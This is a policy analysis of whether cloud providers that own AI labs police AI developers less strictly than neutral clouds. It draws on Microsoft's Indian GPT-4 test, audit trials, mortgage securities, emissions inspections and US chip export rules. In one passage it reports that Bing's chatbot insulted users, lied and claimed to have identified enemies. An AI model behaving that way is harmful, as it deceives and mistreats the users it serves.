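The closest thing to a documented waiver involves Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, with procedures dating from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Microsoft presented the board as evidence that it had prepared for such reviews well before any law required them, and listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

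In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users didn't know they were trying a new model. These details come from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed it. Semafor had already criticised the company for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

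OpenAI's own oversight also failed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, recounts that Altman, the company's chief executive, didn't tell its directors about the Indian test. He had also told them that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

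The Indian test is good evidence that a large company may bypass its own safety review for a product it wants to try out, but weaker evidence about clouds. The model belonged to OpenAI, the product was a search engine, and the rule came from an agreement between the two companies, not Azure's terms. No outside customer is known to have been held to the same rule while Bing escaped it. The accounts rely heavily on OpenAI insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman, although Microsoft's confirmation leaves little doubt that the test took place.

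Microsoft also ignored a warning from OpenAI against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, Business Today (2023) reported. OpenAI had said it would be difficult to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft launched it publicly in February 2023, and users soon received insults, lies and claims that the chatbot had identified its enemies. The outside developer was more cautious than the cloud's owner, but it evidently couldn't stop the launch or chose not to.

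### A limit on Microsoft's own models

Microsoft's lab did work under an unusually strict limit. Its deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, on its own. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also capped the computation it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. By November 2025 the restriction was gone, and Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team.

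No Azure customer is known to have faced a similar cap, so for a time Microsoft's own lab had less freedom than the developers that rented its machines. The cap's purpose was presumably commercial, since it kept OpenAI's largest backer from becoming a direct rival. Still, Microsoft accepted a compute threshold for its own lab, in a contract that gave another company the right and a strong reason to object to a breach. Internal safety rules usually involve no such outside party. In the Indian case OpenAI did object, but too weakly to have any effect, which suggests that the outsider also needs a practical way to stop the work.

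Microsoft reportedly tested xAI's Grok 4, disliked the results and held back from offering it widely. Poor results are a sufficient reason for caution, so this alone doesn't show that Microsoft is tougher on rivals. The treatment would be unequal only if an OpenAI model or one of Microsoft's own had done equally badly in the same tests and been added to the catalogue without delay. Microsoft has published no such comparison.

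### SpaceX

Musk announced that SpaceX could take back its chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This condition would be a good test of whether integrated clouds relax the conditions for their own labs, because SpaceX could apply it to Grok too. SpaceX has announced no such rule for Grok, but it hasn't taken chips away from Anthropic either, so we can't compare how it enforces the condition on each. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 don't show whether SpaceX would be more lenient with Grok, because they came before Musk announced the condition.

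Musk's comparisons of the models suggest how an owner might judge them. In a deposition, Musk linked OpenAI's ChatGPT to user suicides and claimed that Grok had a safer record, according to OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026). Both systems were under regulatory scrutiny at the time. In court that April, Musk warned of AI "killing us all" and argued that nobody who hoped to profit from the technology should control it. OpenAI replied that Musk had been comfortable with a for-profit OpenAI when he had a chance of controlling it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk was suing OpenAI and had strong reason to praise Grok, so he was poorly placed to judge harm by a competitor, but neither the deposition nor the testimony was an act of enforcement.

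SpaceX may care more about Anthropic's rent than about their rivalry. Anthropic is due to pay it about $37 billion a year. If $10 billion of that were margin, a 20% chance of losing Anthropic as a customer would mean an expected loss of $2 billion, more than twice the $0.9 billion at stake for the integrated cloud in the model. On those figures, SpaceX would relax its conditions for Anthropic as well as for Grok.

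### The case for letting the owner supervise

Supporters of integrated oversight can argue that only the owner can supervise a lab properly. An outside cloud usually can't look at a developer's code or data, whereas an owner can read the code, question the researchers and examine a model during training. Microsoft similarly argues that it can secure the machines, the model and the finished product together because it runs the infrastructure on which it trains and deploys its models.

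An integrated cloud also loses more than a neutral one when its lab makes mistakes, and it can order changes much less drastic than cutting off the chips. After Bing's chatbot began insulting people, Microsoft limited the chatbot's responses and kept the service running. A cloud that only rented out the machines could have asked the developer to do this, but if the developer refused, it could only have threatened to suspend a service that many people were using.

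These advantages are the main reason to doubt that moving every lab to an unaffiliated cloud would improve supervision. But Microsoft had the same access and authority before the Indian test, and it used them to go ahead with it. Knowing more about a model improves supervision only if the people who find a problem can delay a release their employer wants.

An owner's losses are also a poor measure of the public's losses. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the owner may count only a small part of it, because courts may not hold it liable and it can't pay out more than it is worth. Ownership should therefore make a company careful about stolen models and embarrassing chatbots, which hurt it directly, but it gives much weaker protection against rare disasters that mostly harm outsiders.

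Letting outsiders test the models is one way to keep the owner's access without relying on its judgement. In May 2026 Microsoft signed agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the agreements as covering tests of its frontier models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that competitors had already agreed to such testing. An institute that runs similar tests on several companies' models could see whether an integrated cloud had released an in-house model with results that made it reject a rival's.

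Microsoft's executives, not the institutes, still make the final decision on a release. In October 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged governments and industry to create "real and effective safety standards" in which the public could have confidence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). If such standards became law and covered internal use, Microsoft's lab would have to meet them too, and its executives could not waive them to launch a product sooner.

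## What do other industries show about gatekeepers with and without a stake?

Governments have long relied on private companies to police others, and researchers have measured how well some of them do it. The four cases below come from phone apps, mortgages, car inspections and factory pollution. None is a close match for a cloud provider that supervises an AI lab, but they differ in who owns the checker, who pays it, who chooses it and who loses money when it makes a mistake. These differences help to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of other factors that usually accompany it.

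### When a gatekeeper can and will refuse

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly benefit from, but might be able to prevent. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. These gatekeepers can prevent misconduct by withholding their cooperation. If an accountant refuses to sign the accounts, the fraud can't easily go ahead.

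Kraakman thought this strategy likely to succeed only under four conditions. The misconduct must be serious and hard to deter by punishing the wrongdoer. Gatekeepers must lack enough incentive of their own to prevent it. They must be able and willing to block it even if the wrongdoer objects or has other gatekeepers to turn to. Finally, the law must be able to make them detect it at a reasonable cost.

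Clouds can easily count a developer's chips but can't judge its safety tests, so they meet the last condition for only some terms. The third condition is the most doubtful, because a developer that dislikes one cloud's terms can try another or arrange its own data centre. An unaffiliated cloud fits Kraakman's definition better than an integrated one. A company that supervises its own lab is hardly a gatekeeper for that lab, because it is one of the main beneficiaries of whatever the lab gets away with.

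Some laws now go further than liability. *The New Gatekeepers* describes companies that must reserve a contractual right to inspect other firms and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. A law on safety terms would require much the same of cloud providers. Van Loo considers this arrangement promising for regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed version would give the enforcing company broad, unaccountable authority.

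### Apple's consent rule

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency on 26 April 2021, as PPC Land's *Apple fined €150 million* (2025) reports. iPhone and iPad apps must now ask for permission before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. Many advertisers use this tracking to decide whom to show their ads. Apple also sells advertising, and it has a separate setting called "Personalized Ads" for the data it gathers itself, according to CPO Magazine's *150 Million Euro Antitrust Fine for Apple Over App Tracking Tool*.

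France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for abusing its dominant position between April 2021 and July 2023, after associations of advertisers and publishers complained. According to its official statement, *Targeted advertising* (2025), the authority found nothing basically wrong with the aim of protecting privacy but considered Apple's way of pursuing it neither necessary nor proportionate. Users of outside apps faced several consent pop-ups, while ITdaily's *France imposes €150 million fine on Apple for disadvantaging external app publishers* reports that the system was simpler for Apple's own apps. The authority called the requirements "artificially complex" and thought they hurt smaller publishers in particular, according to LexBlog's *French Competition Authority Fines Apple €150 Million for Abusive Implementation* (2025).

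This is a legal finding about one company, with no comparison group of phone makers that lack an advertising business. It therefore doesn't show how a neutral platform would have written the rule, or whether it would have written one at all. Apple maintained that the prompt applies to all developers, and it has appealed. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the associations from the case but had not yet decided whether the fine was justified, according to the case summary *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

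Even so, Apple's conduct, as the authority describes it, resembles that of the integrated cloud in the earlier incentive model, which was stricter with rivals than with itself. The advantage lay in details such as how many screens a user had to get through and which setting governed whose data. A cloud could similarly favor its own lab without exempting it from anything. For example, it could ask every developer for documents in a format its own lab already used, so that outside developers would have to prepare them from scratch.

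The authority turned down an early request for interim measures and did not fine Apple until almost four years after the company introduced the rule. An AI developer can train several generations of models in that time. Capital Brief's *Apple hit with €150m fine over tracking system* reported that the authority did not order specific changes and left Apple to work out how to comply.

Ownership may explain why Apple's rule was lopsided, but Apple could impose the rule on outside developers because they had practically no other way onto an iPhone at the time. Few cloud providers have that kind of power over a large AI lab.

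### Mortgage lenders and the firms that resold their loans

The American mortgage market before 2008 offers a much larger sample, and its evidence counts against the neutral-cloud hypothesis. Lenders made home loans and sold them to a sponsor, often a bank. The sponsor set the criteria for the loans, checked the lenders' work and pooled the loans. Investors bought securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid, so the sponsor was a gatekeeper between lenders and investors. Some sponsors belonged to the same company as the lender, and others had no tie to it. If a stake makes gatekeepers lenient, sponsors should have let through more bad loans from lenders in their own company.

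Demiroglu and James (2012), in *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?*, found the opposite. Default rates were significantly lower where the lender was affiliated with the sponsor or with the company that collected the repayments. Their 2009 draft, *Works of Friction?*, covers 526 deals from 2003 to 2007, worth about $375 billion. All involved "Alt-A" mortgages, for which borrowers often supplied little proof of income. By August 2009, deals in which the sponsor's own group had made all the loans had lost 2.1% of their original value on average, compared with 4.4% for deals in which it had made none. The share of loans in foreclosure was 8.5% in the affiliated deals and 15.2% in the unaffiliated ones.

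Much of this gap came from differences in the kinds of loans. In slides on the draft, Demiroglu and James show that adjustable-rate mortgages, which became more expensive as interest rates rose, made up 57% of the average unaffiliated deal and 22% of the average affiliated one. Once they allowed for credit scores, house prices and other recorded differences, the gap in losses shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 0.76. *Mortgage-Backed Securities* (James, 2010), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, overstates the effect by presenting the larger gap as if it already allowed for these differences.

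The remaining gap may not be due to better checking, because lenders decided which loans to sell to outsiders and may have kept the ones they privately knew to be good. No statistical adjustment can correct for what only the lender knew. The crash alone can't explain the gap, because affiliated deals from 2003 to 2005 were already doing better in July 2006, before house prices fell.

Demiroglu and James attribute the result to who stood to lose money. The sponsor usually kept the riskiest slice of each pool, which absorbed the first losses, so a group that owned both the lender and the sponsor lost money on its own bad loans. James puts this slice at 3% of the deal or less. Affiliation had the strongest effect in deals with many poorly documented loans, where the lender's judgement of the borrower mattered most.

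The draft also sets out the opposing theory, that a loan passes one fewer check when the lender and the sponsor are the same company. It cites Benmelech, Dlugosz and Ivashina, who found support for this in securities backed by corporate loans, where loans that the sponsor had made itself were more likely to be downgraded later. Affiliation was thus associated with better results in one market and worse results in another.

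Other research suggests that exposure to loss mattered more than ownership. Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, found lower delinquency in mortgage deals with a larger first-loss slice, for loans that looked equally risky. Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, studied securities backed by commercial property loans. Insiders had sold first-loss slices to other investment vehicles, including affiliated ones, in sales the rest of the market could not see. The companies were as closely tied as before but had less to lose, and the supposedly safer slices became more likely to default.

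Congress responded to the financial crisis with a 2010 reform law that let sponsors go on owning lenders but required them to keep at least 5% of the credit risk and forbade them to hedge or transfer it.

A cloud provider with its own AI lab bears some of the losses from the lab's mistakes, much like the holder of a first-loss slice, but it doesn't bear most of the harm to other people. Investors in mortgage securities demanded higher yields from unaffiliated deals, whereas people whom a dangerous model might harm have no price they can adjust for the risk. Separating the cloud from the lab would remove even the provider's limited exposure, unless the law made the independent cloud liable for harm caused by its customers' models.

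An unaffiliated gatekeeper can partly make up for what it doesn't know by looking for signals of quality. Adelino (2018) found that mortgages performed better when lenders had waited longer before selling them, and that this relationship was especially strong when the lender was unaffiliated with the issuer of the securities. Waiting can be a signal because a lender that is confident in a loan is more willing to hold it. A cloud provider could look for similar signals from a developer, perhaps by delivering chips in stages and checking at each stage whether the developer had kept its earlier promises.

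### Car inspectors with rivals nearby

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to do them. A garage doesn't own its customers' cars, so it is neutral in the sense used here. But drivers choose the garage, and the state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages earn far more from repairs and servicing, which cost over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A strict garage therefore risks losing repair and servicing income worth much more than the test fee.

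Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, allowing for the make, model, age and mileage of the cars. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so this difference equals a little over 1% of all failures. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

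Other details fit deliberate leniency:

- The effect appeared for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose fault records mechanics could erase before a test with less risk of the car being turned away. It practically vanished for newer cars, which faced a stricter limit.
- Stations in their first year responded to a nearby rival about four times as strongly as established ones.
- Competition made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

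Neoclouds resemble the new stations, since they have few long-standing customers and need to win business from much larger companies. The contrast between older and newer cars is more encouraging for safety terms, because it suggests that a test that is hard to fake can hold up even under strong competition. This is another reason for clouds to check certificates instead of judging a developer's testing themselves.

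The hypothesis does not easily explain the 442 stations in the data that inspected only their owners' vehicles. The owners were mainly local governments, universities and utilities. These stations had an obvious stake in the outcome, but they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Among stations with no rival nearby, the in-house stations' pass rate for comparable vehicles was 4.3 percentage points lower than that of stations open to the public.

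Bennett and colleagues used the in-house stations to confirm that competition had an effect, and did not investigate why those stations failed more vehicles. Fleet vans may get heavier use than private cars. A university garage also isn't competing to release a product, as an AI developer is. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a company will always be more lenient with itself than a neutral outsider that needs to keep its customers would be.

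Another limit is that the study infers leniency from pass rates and doesn't observe fraud directly, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't definitively prove that competition was the cause. Because the price is fixed, garages also have few ways to attract drivers apart from passing their cars, whereas clouds can compete on price, chips and delivery dates. On the other hand, New York's garages were lenient even though the state was watching them. In 2010, officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, 66 stations lost their licences and another 109 had them suspended.

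Competition can also discourage misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises research in which companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for those that faced competition. Whether competition discourages misconduct depends largely on what customers want. Many customers will leave a company that behaves badly, but the owner of a high-polluting car wants the garage to cheat on the emissions test, and a developer in a hurry may want its cloud provider to overlook a missing audit.

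### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make a checker honest comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, less than the measurements would usually cost, so some auditors probably never took them all.

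Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed such an audit from a private firm, and chose about half at random for a two-year reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
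2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

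Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share to between 5% and 6%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

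Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the job, not from a better choice of firms. This is probably the trial's most important result for the neutral-cloud hypothesis, because the auditors had been outside firms all along, and for years that had done little to keep their reports honest.

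Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a single package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For instance, repeat visits would do less good if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract business.

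Copying the reform for AI would be harder. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading, but two teams that test a model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one is better at drawing those abilities out. A mismatch would therefore be weak evidence of dishonesty. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

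### What separation would change

| What mattered | Where | What separating clouds from labs would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of a competing business | Apple | Remove it |
| Exposure to loss | Mortgages | Reduce it, unless the law adds liability |
| Who pays the checker | New York, Gujarat | Nothing: developers would still pay the cloud |
| Who chooses the checker | New York, Gujarat | Nothing: developers would still choose the cloud |
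| Outside verification | Gujarat | Nothing directly, though a contract between separate companies leaves more records |

After separation, a cloud provider would be in much the same position as a New York garage, neutral but dependent on customers who can leave. Concern for its reputation might not be enough to keep it strict. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, a paper on certification markets, critics have repeatedly accused even the most established certifiers of laxity, self-dealing and collusion.

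Gujarat's remedies don't transfer easily to the cloud providers themselves. A regulator could hardly assign developers to providers at random, because moving training from one cloud to another is so hard, and a central fund couldn't sensibly pay for all the developers' compute. Uniform terms, like those that payment-card networks and web browsers impose on the companies they deal with, would at least leave developers with less to gain from shopping around.

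The remedies suit safety auditors much better. A public body could assign an auditor to each developer, pay for the work from a levy on all developers and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Inspectors could also check the clouds' work by comparing a sample of their reports with power records, or by requesting the same documents, unannounced, for an in-house training run and a customer's. These checks would be useful whoever owned the cloud.

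Gujarat also offers a model for a more modest role for clouds. The regulator there can order a plant's electricity disconnected, and about 10% of the plants in the study had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the trial. The electricity company needs only a clear order from a body with the authority to give one, and doesn't have to measure the smoke or judge the auditor. If clouds had the same duty, ownership would matter mainly when the order concerned the owner's own lab. A refusal would then be fairly easy to detect, because the chips would still be drawing power.

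## Have clouds without labs been stricter with their customers?

Cloud companies already act as gatekeepers for the US government in one area, export control, which requires a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or companies. The government wants to keep advanced AI chips away from Chinese developers, but a cloud can defeat that policy by renting them the chips without shipping anything. Unaffiliated and integrated clouds have both had to decide whether to rent to Chinese developers, so their choices are the closest thing to a test of the neutral-cloud hypothesis.

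The test is imperfect. A cloud that turns away a Chinese lab is serving American security policy, which is different from making a developer test its models. An integrated cloud also has another reason to refuse, because the Chinese lab may compete with its own lab.

### The customer-identification rule

The first attempt to make clouds identify their customers was aimed at foreign hackers and had little to do with AI. The hackers rented American servers, attacked someone and moved to new servers before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to write rules that would make infrastructure clouds verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. The order also created two "special measures" that let the department restrict accounts from a whole country that hosted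 many offenders, or the accounts of a particular foreigner with a record of malicious activity.

The department asked for comments that September and received 21 replies, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarized in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). Commenters said that clouds didn't all collect the same data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Some thought that capable hackers would get around any identity check, and others warned that foreign customers would move to clouds based outside the United States. The summary doesn't separate clouds with labs from clouds without them, but nothing in it suggests that either kind was voluntarily checking customers strictly.

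By then President Biden's 2023 order on AI had added large training runs to the task. The proposal therefore gave American infrastructure clouds three duties:

- They would verify the identity of foreign customers, under a written programme suited to the cloud's size and risks.
- They would make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.
- They would report any deal in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

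A cloud provider had to report such a deal if it had "knowledge" of it. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness that such a deal was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness from wilful blindness. A provider that rented out thousands of linked chips therefore could not excuse a failure to report by saying it had never asked what they were for.

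The proposal made no distinction by ownership. Google Cloud and the smallest American neocloud would have had the same basic duties. Those duties did not cover American developers, including a cloud's own American lab. A cloud could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good practice against abuse, which would presumably have been easier for large companies with compliance departments.

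Industry and its allies disliked the plan. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal lacked a "coherent and rational scope" and ignored who in the market actually has access to customer information. It wanted the industry to develop its own programmes against abuse first. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) agreed with the aim but called the proposed solutions ineffective.

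The rule then stalled. The January 2025 revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports, though the 2021 order behind the identity checks remained. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. The later Vanderbilt draft bill would have ordered the department to finish the rule, which suggests it was still unfinished then. No final version is publicly known.

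### Renting what a company could not buy

Controls on the chips themselves moved faster. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May 2026. It also covers companies headquartered in Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo.

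In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that export rules do not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips in a neighbouring one.

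Several attempts to tighten the rules had little effect. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS said it would scrap the rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* observed that once this was official, no American export control would restrict cloud rentals. According to Kharon, which sells compliance research, BIS did warn that chips or cloud services for training Chinese companies' models might still need a licence if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That warning gave a cloud provider little reason to investigate a customer that appeared to be an ordinary internet company.

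A January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China went further, but only for those sales. The text in the Federal Register requires the chips' recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures against unauthorised remote users, and the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places. So BIS required more information about the remote users of a data centre in China than about a Chinese lab that rented chips in Europe. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

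The May guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of the gap. Although BIS issued the rule, the bureau's announcement, BIS (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

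Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. BIS judges applications case by case. Chip sellers and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership.

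"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. This is tiny by frontier standards, since a customer running 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the training threshold in Biden's order.

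Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out two features of the rule that make evasion harder. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network as if they were one, so an operator can't avoid it simply by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers and later offers them to a Chinese developer needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export.

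Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. This exemption may be hard to police because a company can train a recommender and a language model on the same chips, and a classifier that only separates training from other work could not tell them apart. The cloud would have to rely largely on its customer's word or inspect the job more closely than most clouds do now.

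The licence duty may also fail to cover chips that stay in the United States, which a Chinese company can rent too. The duty applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centres.

A second part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted to China higher than in most countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian neocloud cannot. Neither part of the rule depends on whether a cloud has an AI lab. The officials who wrote it evidently considered the nationality of a cloud's owner a better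 indicator of risk.

### Who rented chips to Chinese developers?

The best-known rental involves Oracle, which has no frontier lab but invested with OpenAI in Stargate. In June 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. Two small American clouds said they had refused similar requests from ByteDance and China Telecom because the deals seemed to violate the spirit of the chip controls.

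Integrated clouds had Chinese customers too. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the provider, with access through Chinese intermediaries. One of them, Shenzhen University, spent about $28,000 on an AWS account to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Amazon said it complied with the law.

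The larger deals that became public in 2025 involved Asian companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. The Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had gained access to most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips at a site near Osaka run by the Japanese neocloud Datasection.

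Stan writes that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys and rents out Nvidia chips, of passing chips on to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Sending chips there without a licence would be smuggling, but BIS had long treated a Chinese customer's remote use of chips in Malaysia as outside its rules. No public finding has established that Megaspeed broke export law.

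| Provider | Own AI lab? | Reported conduct | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No | Rented Nvidia chips to ByteDance | Apparently lawful at the time |
| Two small American clouds | Apparently not | Refused ByteDance and China Telecom | No law required the refusal |
| AWS | Yes | Supplied Chinese institutions through intermediaries | Apparently lawful at the time |
| Indosat | No | Hosted about 2,300 chips for INF Tech | Apparently lawful at the time |
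| Datasection | No | Ran a site with about 15,000 chips, most of them for Tencent | Apparently lawful at the time |
| Megaspeed | No | Suspected of passing chips to China | Allegation, no public finding |

Renting was apparently legal, but the government may now disagree. Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese companies. The law firm advises such businesses, so it has an interest in contesting those assertions, but Wiley's account of the 2009 and 2014 opinions supports the view that renting was allowed.

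Nothing in these cases suggests that a cloud's affiliation with a lab predicts how strict it is. Clouds with and without labs rented to Chinese customers while it was legal. The biggest known rentals came from unaffiliated clouds, but that may only reflect where Chinese developers looked for capacity or which deals reporters heard about. A hyperscaler that quietly refused a Chinese lab would not appear in the table.

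The two refusals are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Both clouds were small and an order from ByteDance would have been valuable to them, yet they turned it down when no law required them to. They may have acted on principle, or they may have feared that the rules were about to change and that a dispute with Washington would hurt them more than it would hurt Oracle. Even if they acted on principle, strictness varied widely among clouds without labs, which counts against expecting uniform terms from them.

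A better comparison may become possible in 2027. Clouds that serve Chinese developers abroad will have to apply for licences whether or not they have labs, and BIS could then see which of them reported their customers fully. Outsiders probably won't be able to, because the government normally keeps licence applications confidential.

### Are unaffiliated clouds more secure?

Renting to the wrong customer is one way for a rival government to benefit from a cloud's machines. Stealing a model from them is another, and here there is at least an agreed scale. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at the think tank RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

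1. amateurs
2. professionals who make a moderate effort or don't aim at a particular target
3. criminal gangs and insiders
4. the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking agencies
5. those agencies' top-priority operations

RAND thought that no company could reach the fifth level at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The scale measures how well a model is protected wherever its weights are stored, so a developer can't reach a higher level than its cloud allows. But no known public assessment rates individual clouds on this scale, so any comparison of CoreWeave's safety with Google's has to rely on less suitable evidence.

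In the November 2025 edition of ClusterMAX, a rating of AI clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, only CoreWeave received the top grade, platinum. Oracle, Nebius, Crusoe and Fluidstack received gold, as did Microsoft's Azure, while Amazon and Google received silver, one grade lower. These results look good for the unaffiliated clouds, but the grades mostly show how good a cloud is for running AI jobs. Security was only one of ten criteria, which also included storage, networking and price. Many small neoclouds also did badly, so CoreWeave is not typical of neoclouds.

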